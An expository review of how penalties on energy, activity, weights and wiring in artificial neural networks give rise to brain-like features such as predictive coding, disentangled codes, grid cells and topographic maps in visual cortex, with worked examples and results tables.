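Ali, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, tested whether predictive coding would develop in networks trained only to save energy. They showed recurrent networks sequences of ten handwritten digits in numerical order, starting at a random digit and going back to 0 after 9. They picked each image at random from a large collection, so the network could learn which digit came next but not exactly how it would look.

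The images have 28 × 28 pixels, and the network has 784 units, one for each pixel. At every step, the total input to a unit is

u = x + p,

where x is the brightness of the unit's pixel, between 0 and 1, and p is the sum of the signals it receives through the network's own connections, based on activity at the previous step. If u is positive, the unit's output equals u, and otherwise the output is zero. Training changes only the connections among the units, so the network cannot save energy by learning to ignore the image. The loss is the average of |u| over all units and steps, and there is no other task.

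If a pixel has a brightness of 0.8, the unit's total input is zero only when p is −0.8. The signals that make up p depend on the previous step, before the current image affects the network, so the network can get p right only by predicting the image. Errors in either direction raise the loss. If p is −0.5, the total input is 0.3. If p is −2, the total input is −1.2, which adds 1.2 to the loss even though the unit's output is zero.

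After training, the internal signals formed a rough negative of the coming digit and cancelled much of it. As the sequence went on, the negative became sharper and the network used less energy. Ali and colleagues interpret this as the network combining evidence from several images to estimate its place in the sequence.

### What the penalty counts

The networks learned to predict their input because of the specific quantity that was penalized. When Ali and colleagues trained a second group of networks with a penalty on the units' outputs alone, these networks produced strong, imprecise inhibition that did not improve over the sequence. For a pixel with a brightness of 0.8, signals of −0.8, −2 and −20 all give an output of zero, so they incur the same penalty. Since brightness never exceeds 1, any signal of −1 or below silences the unit whatever the next image is, and the network can minimize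 this penalty without predicting which digit is coming.

Blanket inhibition also uses energy because it requires large negative weights. Ali and colleagues defined energy use as one third average activity plus two thirds average synaptic transmission, which they calculated by multiplying each unit's output by the strengths of its connections. The networks with the output penalty had much lower activity than the predictive ones but far higher transmission, so they used more energy overall. They still used more when the weight on activity ranged from zero to ten times the original.

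A third group of networks had a penalty on output and on the squared weights. These networks used about as little energy as the predictive ones, partly because Ali and colleagues had tuned the strength of the weight penalty to match the two as closely as possible. But they still relied on broad inhibition instead of targeted predictions. Networks can therefore save energy without a predictive code, and the form of the penalty determines whether they learn one.

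The total input u is also an imperfect measure of energy use, since large positive and negative signals could cancel and leave u small while the synapses remained active. Ali and colleagues show mathematically that noise rules this out, because large weights amplify random variation in the signals and so increase |u|. Minimizing |u| in a noisy network therefore also keeps the weights small.

A more basic objection is that the loss almost builds prediction into the experiment. If the network's prediction is −p, then |u| = |x − (−p)| is the error of that prediction. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that minimizing energy in this form is practically the same as predicting the input. They reply that the loss does not specify how units should divide the work, and that predictive coding as a theory of the cortex is a claim about that division. The appearance of distinct groups of units is therefore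 stronger evidence for their thesis than the prediction itself.

### Prediction units and error units

To find the groups, Ali and colleagues used the fact that training pushes every unit's total input towards zero. A unit whose input stays away from zero adds to the loss, so it probably saves more energy elsewhere. For each unit and each digit, they computed an interval of about 2.6 estimated standard deviations on either side of the median input at the last step of the sequence. If the interval excluded zero for at least one digit, they labelled the unit a prediction unit. On average, 16.7 of the 784 units qualified.

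To find error units, they replaced the second-to-last digit of a sequence with one that broke the order. They counted a unit as an error unit if its average response to that digit differed clearly from its response in a normal sequence. About 552 units met this criterion, and a few of these also met the criterion for prediction units. Most error units were in the middle of the image, where the digits appear. The prediction units were near the edges, where the pixels are almost always black, so units there receive little input from the image and can carry other signals.

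These labels describe how units respond. Ali and colleagues used lesions to test whether the prediction units also cause the improvement in predictions. When they silenced all the prediction units, energy use still fell after the first image but then stopped falling. The network's internal signal stayed at a rough first prediction that resembled the median of all the digit images. The median is the best fixed prediction for a loss based on absolute errors, so the network behaved as if it no longer had information about its position in the sequence. Silencing the same number of other units had little effect.

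The lesions also separated two kinds of predictive inhibition. Error units inhibit each other immediately but coarsely, and this inhibition survives the loss of the prediction units. Prediction units inhibit more accurately but need at least two steps, one for the image to activate them and another for them to inhibit the other units. As a sequence continued, inhibition from the error units weakened and inhibition from the prediction units grew. Ali and colleagues compare this to the cortex, where higher areas work on longer timescales than lower ones, although their network has only one layer.

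Ali and colleagues repeated the experiment with small colour photographs from ten categories, shown in a fixed category order. The lesions had the same effect. The networks were larger, with 3,072 units, but averaged only 1.8 prediction units and about 179 error units, and the number of error units varied widely between networks. They attribute the drop to the lack of permanently dark pixels in photographs. When they added spare units that received no input from the image, the prediction units consistently appeared among them. The division into prediction and error units therefore depends on both the penalty and where the network has unused capacity.

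### Predicting across eye movements

A fixed order of digits is easy to predict. People move their eyes about three times a second, and each movement changes the whole image on the retina, yet the world appears stable. One proposed explanation is *predictive remapping*, in which the brain uses a copy of its command to the eye muscles to predict what the eyes will see next.

Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann (2025), in *Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency*, applied the same penalty to this problem. Their network saw greyscale photographs through a square window half the width and height of the image. The window moved through seven positions generated by a model of human gaze. Shortly before each move, the network received that move's direction and distance. Training again minimized only the average absolute input to the units in an input layer and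 two hidden layers of 2,048 units each.

When tested on new photographs, the network sent a smooth pattern of inhibition back to its input layer that roughly matched the view after the coming eye movement. Its energy loss was lower than if it had subtracted the average brightness, an average view or the previous view. The loss was higher when Nortmann and colleagues shuffled the movement signals or trained networks without them. A network with a smaller window, whose successive views overlapped less, had a higher loss than the main network but a lower one than all these comparisons. The predictions therefore did not come only from parts of the scene that were already in view.

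The network received only relative movements, but it learned to keep track of its position in the picture. Each sequence began at the centre, so the position is the sum of the movements so far. A linear readout of the hidden units' activity recovered the horizontal and vertical positions with R² values of 0.91 and 0.93, where 1 would be perfect.

Nortmann and colleagues then silenced the 22 of the 4,096 hidden units that contributed most to this readout. The network's inhibition stopped matching the future view and began to match the current one. Its correlation with the expected pattern for the future view fell from 0.46 to 0.05, while its correlation with the pattern for the current view was 0.58 after the lesion. The lesioned network's energy loss was no longer better than that of networks that had never received movement signals. Silencing 22 random units made no notable difference.

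Networks with the same structure, trained instead to name the objects in the scenes or to give similar responses to different views of one scene, used more energy and did not develop a readable code for position, so the code does not follow from the architecture or the images alone. The experiment does not separate saving energy from predicting the input, because the penalty is the same one that Ali and colleagues used and again amounts to a prediction error. It does show that this penalty can produce a useful intermediate variable, the position in the picture, that is not in the loss.

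### Comparing signals inside a neuron

Real neurons receive signals in different parts of the cell. In *Energy optimization induces predictive-coding properties in a multi-compartment spiking neural network model*, Zhang, Chitic and Bohté (2025) used a three-layer network of spiking neurons, in which each neuron has two compartments. The main cell body receives signals from the layer below, and a separate branch receives signals from the layer above. The energy cost is the average absolute difference between the voltages of the two compartments.

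Unlike the networks that only had to save energy, these networks also had to recognize handwritten digits, and Zhang and colleagues added the energy cost to the task loss. The cost raised the average error slightly, from 1.83% in ten networks without it to 2.41% in ten networks with it, and stronger penalties reduced spiking and accuracy further. The networks with the cost fired less in every layer and had smaller weights, so the voltage difference works as a stand-in for energy use.

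For the remaining tests, Zhang and colleagues picked one network of each kind at random and compared the energy-trained one with an earlier version of the control that had the same accuracy. They left the input blank and held the output layer at the values for a chosen digit. A decoder could reconstruct an image of that digit from the spikes in the lower layers of the energy-trained network, but the control's reconstructions looked the same for different digits. The energy-trained network also filled in the covered half of a 3 when they set its output layer to "3".

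They then showed a full image while holding the output layer at either the correct digit or a wrong one. Voltages and firing rates differed more between the two conditions in the energy-trained network, especially in the highest layer. Making the top-down signal less certain steadily reduced the difference. Neurons in brain recordings also respond differently to expected and unexpected stimuli, but the comparison is qualitative and rests on a single pair of networks.

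No separate error neurons developed, because each neuron compares the signals from above and below within itself. A similar energy penalty divided the units into two groups in the other architecture, so the circuit depends on the available components as well as on the penalty. The objection to the digit experiment also applies here, since Zhang and colleagues note that one can read the voltage difference either as electrical energy or as a mismatch between top-down and bottom-up signals.

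### What happens without the penalty

If penalties make networks more like brains, then networks trained without them should resemble brains less, even when they do the task equally well. To test this, Sussillo, Churchland and colleagues (2015), in *A neural network that finds a naturalistic solution*, recorded from the motor cortex and arm muscles of two monkeys that made 27 kinds of reach, some of them curving around obstacles. They then trained recurrent networks of 300 units to produce the recorded muscle activity. The networks received a signal that identified the reach, derived from neural activity before the movement, but no information about neural activity during it.

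One version of the network had penalties on its squared input and output weights, its firing rates, and complicated dynamics, meaning patterns of activity that persist or interact when the task doesn't require it. The other version had none of these. The two versions reproduced each monkey's muscle activity equally well.

To compare a network with the recordings, Sussillo and colleagues used canonical correlation analysis. This method finds a weighted combination of the network's units and a weighted combination of the recorded neurons whose activities match as closely as possible over time and across reaches. It then finds a second pair, and so on. The score is the average correlation over the first ten pairs. If the network and the cortex contained the same ten patterns in different mixtures, the score would be 1. The table gives the results for one monkey.

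| Measure | Motor cortex | Network with penalties | Network without penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in muscle activity | – | 7% | 7% |
| Change in activity explained by pure oscillations | 60% | 61% | 35% |
| Frequencies of the main oscillations (Hz) | 2.1, 1.3, 0.9 | 2.4, 1.6, 0.9 | 1.3, 0.8, 0.6 |
| Average correlation with motor cortex | – | 0.74 | between 0.49 and 0.59 |

The last entry is a range because it covers four comparison models: the network without penalties, an untrained network, and two models whose units respond to features of the hand's movement, such as its speed. An untrained network scores around 0.5 or a little higher on this measure, so the gap between 0.74 and the other scores matters more than its size suggests.

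The main comparison is confounded because the networks without penalties also started training with stronger random connections, which produce more complicated activity from the outset. In a second experiment, Sussillo and colleagues started from very complicated activity and applied the penalties during training. The network learned the muscle activity quickly, but its similarity to motor cortex kept increasing throughout training, even as its error rose very slightly in the second half. When they turned the penalties off, the trained network resembled motor cortex only slightly more than an untrained one, so the increase in similarity came from the penalties.

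The penalties also made the muscle output much less sensitive to random changes in the inputs or connections. A brain with noisy signals and unreliable synapses would need this robustness.

Sussillo and colleagues compare their result to the one for natural images, where edge patterns appeared only with a sparsity penalty. They describe the effect as a preference for simple solutions and do not claim that energy is the cause. Penalties on firing rates and weights correspond roughly to the resources the brain uses for spikes and synapses, while a penalty on complicated dynamics has no obvious physical counterpart. Sussillo and colleagues removed all three penalties together, so we can't tell from their comparison which one mattered. They report that an ordinary penalty on the squared recurrent weights gives similar results to the penalty on dynamics, which suggests that a physically plausible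 penalty might be enough.

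## When a price on activity gives each neuron its own variable

Some neurons respond to a single variable that an experimenter can name, such as the animal's position or head direction. Others respond to a mixture of variables, which is called mixed selectivity, and it isn't obvious why a brain should contain both kinds. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) proposes an explanation based on two constraints, that activity uses energy and that firing rates cannot be negative. Under these constraints, the code that uses the least energy often gives each neuron one variable. Machine learning researchers call such a code *disentangled*.

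### Why mixing takes extra activity

Suppose two neurons have to represent two variables, s₁ and s₂. Each variable is either 1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. In a separate code, each neuron follows one variable. In a code rotated by 45 degrees, one neuron follows the sum of the variables and the other follows their difference. Every neuron also needs a constant baseline, b, just large enough to keep its lowest activity at zero:

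separate: z₁ = s₁ + b, z₂ = s₂ + b

rotated: z₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 + b, z₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2 + b

In the separate code, the lowest value of s₁ is −1, so a baseline of 1 is enough. In the rotated code, the sum falls to −√2, or about −1.41, when both variables are −1, so the baseline must be about 1.41. The difference reaches the same minimum when s₁ is −1 and s₂ is 1.

| s₁, s₂ | Separate code: z₁, z₂ | Sum of squares | Rotated code: z₁, z₂ | Sum of squares |
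|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 8 | 2.83, 1.41 | 10 |
| 1, −1 | 2, 0 | 4 | 1.41, 2.83 | 10 |
| −1, 1 | 0, 2 | 4 | 1.41, 0 | 2 |
| −1, −1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 1.41 | 2 |
| Average | | 4 | | 6 |

The total mean squared activity is 6 for the rotated code and 4 for the separate code, and the whole difference comes from the baselines. A neuron's mean squared activity equals its variance plus the square of its mean, here its baseline. Both codes have a total variance of 2. The squared baselines add 1 + 1 = 2 in the separate code and 2 + 2 = 4 in the rotated one. If firing rates could be negative, neither code would need a baseline, and both totals would be 2.

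Whittington and colleagues proved this for any number of independent variables with mean 0, variance σ² and a range from −a to a. If each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of the variables plus the smallest possible baseline, the average energy is

E = (1 + a²/σ²) C + a² Σ |Mⱼₖ| |Mⱼₗ|.

C is the total variance of the neurons. It is held fixed because the activity penalty would otherwise be smallest when every neuron was silent. Mⱼₖ is the weight of variable k in neuron j, and the sum runs over all neurons and all ordered pairs of different variables, k and l. The sum is zero only if no neuron responds to more than one variable. In the example, a and σ² are both 1 and C is 2, so the first term is 4. Each of the two rotated neurons has a weight of 1/√2 on both variables, so it adds ½ for each order of the pair, or 1 in all. The total is therefore 6.

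Brains rarely receive variables separately. In a second theorem, the neurons receive only mixtures of the variables, and a linear readout with a fixed sum of squared weights has to reconstruct those mixtures exactly. The linear code with the lowest activity penalty still gives each neuron at most one variable. The proof requires the variables to be mixed with equal strength and along perpendicular directions. Random mixing comes close to this when there are many measurements and few variables.

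The published version of the second theorem does not hold as stated, and Whittington and colleagues later corrected its assumptions. It required the sum of squared readout weights to be finite but not fixed, so a network could always save more energy by shrinking its activity and enlarging those weights, and no lowest-energy code existed. It also required firing rates strictly above zero, whereas the corrected version allows zero. Finally, it did not require neurons to respond linearly, and the theorem is false without that requirement. The counterexample uses four neurons and two variables spread evenly between −1 and 1. One pair of neurons signals the positive and negative parts of the variables' rotated sum, and the other pair does the same for their difference. Every neuron responds to both variables, but none needs a baseline, and the code uses half the energy of the best linear one.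 Pairs aligned with the original variables would use the same energy, so in this case non-negativity and energy minimisation do not favour either arrangement.

The evidence for networks with nonlinear units is experimental. Whittington and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of six independent variables. They required activity to be non-negative and penalized squared activity and squared weights. The weight penalty keeps the network from shrinking its activity indefinitely. With all three constraints, the networks developed a separate group of units for each variable. Removing any one constraint produced units that mixed variables.

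When Whittington and colleagues also cubed the inputs, so that a deep network first had to undo a nonlinear distortion, the early layers still mixed the variables and only the later ones separated them. On a standard benchmark of images with six underlying factors, networks with these constraints separated the factors about as well as methods designed to do so, and often better.

A sparsity penalty does not give each neuron its own variable when the variables are independent. Suppose the neurons in the example can have negative activity and the penalty is the sum of their absolute activities, as in Olshausen and Field's model. The separate code then has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 in every case. The rotated code always has one silent neuron and one at ±1.41, for a total of 1.41, so the penalty favours mixing. Whittington and colleagues found no separation of independent variables at any strength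 of sparsity penalty they tried, but the penalty did separate categories, of which only one is present at a time.

### Which combinations can occur

Independence is a strong assumption, since most variables in an animal's life are related. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, showed that the proof does not need it. The important question is whether the variables can take their extreme values together. (By "modularity" they mean one variable per neuron, which is unrelated to the wiring score Q.)

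Suppose that the pair (s₁, s₂) now takes only the values (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), again equally often. Each variable still ranges from −1 to 1, so the separate code still needs a baseline of 1. But one variable is always 0, so the sum and difference of the two, divided by √2, never fall below −0.71. The rotated code therefore needs a baseline of only 0.71.

| s₁, s₂ | Separate code: z₁, z₂ | Sum of squares | Rotated code: z₁, z₂ | Sum of squares |
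|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 2, 1 | 5 | 1.41, 1.41 | 4 |
| −1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 2 | 5 | 1.41, 0 | 2 |
| 0, −1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1.41 | 2 |
| Average | | 3 | | 2 |

Now the rotated code has the lower activity penalty, 2 rather than 3. The variables in this example are uncorrelated, so an ordinary correlation analysis would not reveal the relation that makes mixing them worthwhile.

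Strongly related variables can also favour a separate code. In the first example, if (1, 1) and (−1, −1) each occur 40% of the time and the other two combinations 10% each, the variables have a correlation of 0.6. The activity penalty is still 4 for the separate code and 6 for the rotated one, because all four corners still occur and so the baselines have to be as large as before.

Dorrell and colleagues turned this reasoning into an exact test for linear codes. For two variables, you can do the test by plotting every data point relative to the mean and drawing an ellipse around the centre. The ellipse's size depends on how far each variable reaches on its shorter side, and it tilts if the variables are correlated. If a band stretched around the outermost data points encloses the ellipse, each neuron in the most efficient code represents a single variable. Otherwise, at least some neurons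 should mix variables.

In both examples the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. The band around (±1, ±1) is a square that just encloses the circle. The band around (±1, 0) and (0, ±1) is a diamond whose sides come within 0.71 of the centre, so it cuts through the circle. Dorrell and colleagues showed that the boundary between separate and mixed codes can be sharp. In one dataset, removing a single point changed the best code from separate to mixed.

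They then tested the idea in nonlinear networks, which the proof does not cover. In one task, a network received an image with a single lit pixel and was trained to output which of nine regions the pixel was in and its position within that region. With non-negative units and penalties on activity and weights, separate hidden units represented region and position when the two were independent. Removing extreme combinations of region and position from the training data made units mix the two variables, but removing combinations along the diagonal did not. For the same amount of statistical dependence, correlations that left every combination possible caused less mixing than removing extreme combinations did. A network that compressed naturalistic images showed the same pattern.

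The rule also applies to signals that change over time. A linear recurrent network that has to produce two regular oscillations should represent them in separate neurons if the ratio of their frequencies is irrational, because every combination of values then eventually occurs. If one oscillation is exactly twice as fast as the other, some combinations never occur. For example, cos(2t) is always 1 when cos(t) is 1 or −1. The most efficient network in this case mixes the two oscillations in the same neurons, and trained networks did the same.

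The exact test assumes that the neurons allow perfect reconstruction, so a combination that occurs once in a million cases counts as much as a common one. Dorrell and colleagues found that networks allowed to trade some accuracy for lower penalties ignore very rare combinations. They leave open how noise, sparse connections and anatomical constraints would change the results.

The theory adds a possible explanation for mixed selectivity. The usual explanation is that mixed neurons let a simple readout compute complicated functions of several variables, as the task required in the networks with wiring penalties described earlier. Dorrell and colleagues show that mixing can save energy even when the task only requires reporting the variables.

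Some apparent mixing may also come from the analysis. Dorrell and colleagues simulated an animal keeping track of three objects whose positions were correlated but could occur in any combination, and each neuron came to represent one object. An experimenter who knew about only two of the objects would find that the neurons representing the third seemed to respond to both of the others. They do not think this explains all mixed selectivity. Some neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a region involved in navigation, combine position and velocity because updating an estimate of position requires it.

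### The same information in different neurons

The separate and rotated codes carry the same information. In the first example, a reader can recover the variables from the separate code as s₁ = z₁ − 1 and s₂ = z₂ − 1, and from the rotated code as s₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 − 2 and s₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. Both readouts are exact, and in both the squared weights add up to 2. Any later stage of the network could therefore compute the same outputs from either code with the same sum of squared weights. The penalty on activity determines which code the network uses without changing what it computes, so the network's inputs and outputs alone don't reveal which code it has.

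Whittington and Dorrell generalize this in terms of symmetries, changes to a network that leave its function the same. Scaling is one example, since halving every activity and doubling the weights that read it out gives the same output. Penalizing both activity and weights removes this symmetry by making one scale best. Rotation is another symmetry, which non-negative firing rates and a penalty on energy use together remove, provided the variables have a suitable range. The last is permutation, or swapping two neurons along with all their connections. This makes no difference in an ordinary artificial network, but it does in a brain, where neurons have positions and longer connections use more resources.

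A penalty can also affect which algorithm a network learns. Whittington and Dorrell discuss a task devised by Jarvis and colleagues, in which a network classifies four points, each with three coordinates. The first two coordinates form an "exclusive or" problem, which requires a nonlinear solution. The third coordinate separates the two classes by a gap, so it is also enough to give the answer. When the gap is wide, trained networks use two neurons to read the answer from the third coordinate. When it is narrow, they solve the "exclusive or" problem with one neuron for each point.

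Jarvis and colleagues attributed the switch to how quickly the network learns each solution. Whittington and Dorrell calculate that the energy penalties favour the same switch. The two solutions agree on the four training points but would disagree on a new point whose third coordinate contradicted the first two. The energy penalties therefore affect how the network generalizes, as the length penalty did in the two-input network at the start. Rotating a linear code and its readout together does not change how the network generalizes.

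Whittington and Dorrell argue that if physical constraints shape single neurons this reliably, recordings from single neurons can reveal which algorithm a brain uses. Their argument depends on how reliably these constraints produce the responses experimenters find, and grid cells have become the main disputed case.

### Grid cells and the modeller's choices

Grid cells, in the entorhinal cortex, fire whenever an animal reaches any point of a triangular lattice that covers the floor. They form groups called modules, and the cells in each module share a lattice spacing and orientation. The spacing grows by a factor of about 1.4 from one module to the next. Most researchers link grid cells to *path integration*, in which an animal keeps track of its position by adding up its own movements, much as the network of Nortmann and colleagues did with eye movements.

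Whittington and colleagues trained a model to predict its location, the presence of objects and the best action at each place. They penalized activity and weights, kept the units non-negative, and required every movement to change the activity in a consistent way, as path integration does. When objects could appear anywhere, some units developed grid-like patterns that did not depend on the objects, and others fired at a particular distance and direction from an object, as *object-vector cells* do in rodents. Without non-negativity, the model developed only one kind of unit, which had several irregular firing fields. When the objects always stayed in the same places, the grid patterns became distorted around them.

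Experiments on animals have produced a similar contrast. Boccara and colleagues (2019) found that grid patterns shifted towards rewarded places, while Butler and colleagues (2019) found that rewards rotated the patterns but left the cells responding only to position. Whittington and colleagues attributed the difference to whether reward and position were independent, but Dorrell and colleagues point out that the two were dependent in both experiments. Butler and colleagues alternated fixed reward sites with periods of random rewards, so every combination of position and reward could occur. Boccara and colleagues kept the possible sites fixed for a whole day, which ruled out some combinations.

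Dorrell and colleagues tested this account by training recurrent networks to report both their position and their displacement from a reward. They varied the proportion of simulated rooms in which the reward sites were fixed. The networks kept separate units for position and reward unless the sites were fixed in every room, in which case the units mixed the two. The account fits both experiments, but the researchers already knew those results when they developed it, and they say it still needs experimental validation.

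Sorscher, Mel and colleagues studied a separate question, why grid cells have a hexagonal pattern at all. *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019) connects networks trained to navigate with older models in which hand-tuned connections generate the pattern. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* reports that recurrent networks trained to path-integrate develop hexagonal grid cells if their firing rates cannot be negative.

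Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, objected that such results depend mostly on the modeller's choices. They trained more than 11,000 networks on simulated walks through a square arena 2.2 metres wide, concentrating on settings that had produced grid cells before. Most learned to estimate position to within 10 cm, but few developed even one unit with a clearly grid-like pattern.

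Whether grids appeared depended on how the network had to report its position. Networks that reported coordinates developed none, and neither did those whose outputs imitated *place cells* (neurons that fire in one or a few places) with simple bell-shaped firing fields. Grids appeared when each output had a central peak surrounded by a ring of inhibition, which real place cells lack, and then only for particular versions of that shape.

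An output of this shape varies most strongly at one spatial scale, which favours internal patterns with a matching spacing. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the width of the outputs set the spacing of the grids, so the models did not predict the spacing. Almost all the networks that formed grids had only one module. In a further search of 1,086 networks, within the range where Sorscher and colleagues' theory implied that grids should form, only one had higher grid scores than the reference networks, and two others that differed from it only in their random seed did not. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that these models would probably never have predicted grid cells if experimenters hadn't already found them.

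In *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues disputed the main analysis and simulations behind this claim and argued that they should be understood in the context of their own earlier theory. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues maintained in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023) that grids almost never develop unless researchers insert them by means unrelated to path integration. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested the theory's assumptions in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023) and concluded that grid cells in animals probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

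The objection is strong against the claim that path integration alone produces grid cells. Requiring non-negative rates does not make that claim hold, because many of the 11,000 networks had them. The objection applies less directly to models that penalize energy use, since the settings Schaeffer and colleagues list include a penalty on weights but none on activity. They also argue that such networks need much more inductive bias before they can model the brain accurately, and physical constraints could supply some of it.

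Dorrell, Latham and colleagues (2022) took that approach in *Actionable Neural Representations*, combining non-negativity and energy costs with a mathematical description of path integration to search for the best code for position. That code contains several modules of grid cells, which the networks of Schaeffer and colleagues almost never had. The modules differ in spacing, and their underlying spatial frequencies are not simple multiples of each other. Oscillations at these frequencies can therefore take any combination of values, so by the rule for oscillations they belong in separate neurons. This model also depends on its designers' choices, including how to score a code for position.

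Whittington and colleagues' claim about separate neurons does not depend on how this dispute ends. They say their theory covers when different neurons should encode different variables but does not explain why the neurons for position fire in a lattice.

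## How spatial constraints produce maps like those in cortex

A penalty on activity can determine which variables a neuron responds to, but not where the neuron lies. In the cortex, neurons with similar responses usually lie close together, forming a *topographic map*. The edge orientation that neurons prefer changes smoothly across the first visual area, V1, except at *pinwheels*, points where all orientations meet. In later visual areas on the underside of the brain, neurons that respond most strongly to faces, places, bodies or written words form separate patches.

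Researchers test whether limits on wiring could produce such maps by giving the units of a vision network positions on a simulated sheet of cortex and adding a penalty that depends on those positions. Some penalize long connections, as in the recurrent networks described earlier, while others penalize differences between the responses of neighbouring units.

### Penalizing long connections or dissimilar neighbours

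Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut (2022), in *A connectivity-constrained computational account of topographic organization in primate high-level visual cortex*, penalized long connections. They took a network already trained on photographs of faces, objects and scenes and added three layers to represent the inferotemporal cortex, which primates use to recognize objects. Each layer is a sheet of 32 × 32 units with sides of length 1. The new layers learned to sort images into 300 categories while minimizing

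task loss + λ Σ D² × W²/(1 + W²),

where W is the strength of a connection, D is the distance it spans, and the sum covers the connections within and between layers. A connection of strength 1 that spans half the sheet has a penalty of 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, while one that spans a tenth of it has a penalty of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. Tripling the strength raises either penalty by only 80%, so how far a connection reaches matters more than how strong it is.

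This penalty alone did not produce much of a map. Clear maps appeared when Blauch and colleagues also copied two features of real neurons: separate units for excitation and inhibition, and only excitatory connections between layers. The second feature had the larger effect. A plausible reason is that short connections make neighbouring units draw on the same few inputs, but without it neighbours can still respond in opposite ways if one weights those inputs positively and the other negatively.

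Margalit, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization*, penalized dissimilar responses instead. An earlier network of this type, in *Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Networks (TDANNs) predict face selectivity topography* (2019), had developed an arrangement of face-selective and object-selective units similar to the one in monkeys. Margalit and colleagues extended the idea to almost every layer of an 18-layer network, with sheets sized to match areas of the human visual system. For each pair of units in a neighbourhood, they computed the correlation between the two units' responses, r, and the distance between the units, d. The penalty for a layer is

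1 − corr(r, 1/(d + 1)),

where corr is the correlation across all the pairs.

Suppose three units lie in a row, with distances of 1, 2 and 3 between the pairs. The values of 1/(d + 1) are then 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25. If the response correlations are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, they are exactly proportional to these values, and the penalty is 0. If the correlations are instead 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, so that the most distant pair responds most alike, the penalty is about 1.93, close to the maximum of 2. Correlations of 0.06, 0.04 and 0.03 also give a penalty of 0, because only their relative sizes matter.

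| | Blauch and colleagues | Margalit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the penalty discourages | Long connections | Neighbours that respond less alike than distant units |
| Penalty | Σ D² × W²/(1 + W²) | 1 − corr(r, 1/(d + 1)) |
| Weight in the total loss | 0.05 | 0.25 for each layer |
| Task | Naming the category of an image | Recognizing altered copies of the same image, without category labels |
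| Additional constraints | Separate excitatory and inhibitory units; only excitation between layers | Positions arranged before training |

Margalit and colleagues had to arrange the units' positions in advance because their network is convolutional, so it applies the same weights at every location in the image. Changing one unit's weights therefore changes those of many others, and a random layout may not allow a smooth map. They first trained a copy of the network without the penalty and swapped its units until neighbours responded similarly to striped patterns. Then they fixed the positions, reset the weights and trained the network again.

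Blauch and colleagues object that a penalty on responses imposes a map directly instead of deriving it from limits on connections. Margalit and colleagues found some evidence that smooth maps and short wiring go together. They estimated the length of fibre needed to link the groups of units that the same image activated in successive layers. Stronger smoothness penalties reduced this length, although it played no part in training. Their network has no connections within a layer, so the result applies only to wiring between areas.

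### How well the maps match the brain

The networks of Blauch and colleagues developed clusters of units selective for faces, objects and scenes, and units farther apart responded less similarly. The clusters were highly specialized but were not fully separate modules.

Margalit and colleagues compared an early layer of their network with V1 in macaques, and a late layer with the ventral temporal cortex of eight people. The human data came from fMRI, a scanning method that tracks blood oxygen. The table compares networks trained with and without the spatial penalty. The ranges span networks trained from different random starting weights, except the human range, which shows how closely people's responses matched each other's.

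| Measure | Brain | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of units sharply tuned to orientation | 45% | 20–31% | 35–50% |
| Smoothness of the orientation map | 0.68 | 0.64–0.83 | 0.28–0.39 |
| Pinwheels per squared column spacing | about 3.1 | 2.0–2.3 | 0.2–0.8 |
| Similarity to human responses to five image categories | 0.72–0.75 | 0.69–0.73 | 0.65–0.68 |
| Accuracy in naming objects | – | 43.9% | 48.5% |

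Column spacing is the distance between neighbouring areas that prefer the same orientation. Using it as the unit of measurement hides a difference in scale, since the spacing was about 3.5 mm in the network and 1 mm in macaques. The penalty made the maps much more like those in V1, but it left too few units sharply tuned to orientation and lowered accuracy by 4.6 percentage points.

In the late layer, the number and size of category patches did not differ significantly from those in people. Units selective for faces and for bodies overlapped about as much as in people, but units selective for faces and for places lay further apart. The network also developed patches for objects, which did not appear in the human scans. It had a large central patch for places with face patches on either side, an arrangement not found in people.

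The agreement comes partly from tuning, because Margalit and colleagues chose the penalty strength by comparing the networks with brain data. Blauch and colleagues similarly chose the strength that produced the most topographic organization. A single number can't be fitted separately to each measure, though, and Margalit and colleagues found that strengths between 0.1 and 0.25 matched best on most measures in both areas. *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks* reports that Margalit and colleagues' networks reproduce the division between animate and inanimate things in ventral visual cortex, but not the map in lateral visual cortex, which follows how people act on objects and wasn't used for tuning.

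The penalty also substantially improved the networks' match to the human brain when Margalit and colleagues paired each unit with a single small volume of brain tissue. Weighted combinations of units, however, predicted brain responses equally well with and without the penalty. The two kinds of network therefore seem to carry similar information but divide it differently among their units, like the separate and rotated codes in the previous section.

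### What the images and the objective contribute

Category-selective units can emerge without a spatial penalty. In *Contrastive Learning Explains the Emergence and Function of Visual Category Selectivity*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) obtained them by training networks without labels. In the networks of Margalit and colleagues, such units formed patches only with the penalty.

The penalty's effect depended on the training task, however. When Margalit and colleagues trained the network to name objects with the same penalty strength, the early layer had about as many pinwheels as before, but the late layer had no category patches, compared with an average of 1.2 after training without labels. An older version of the penalty, which required response correlations to equal 1/(d + 1) instead of rising and falling with it, produced almost no patches at the same strength.

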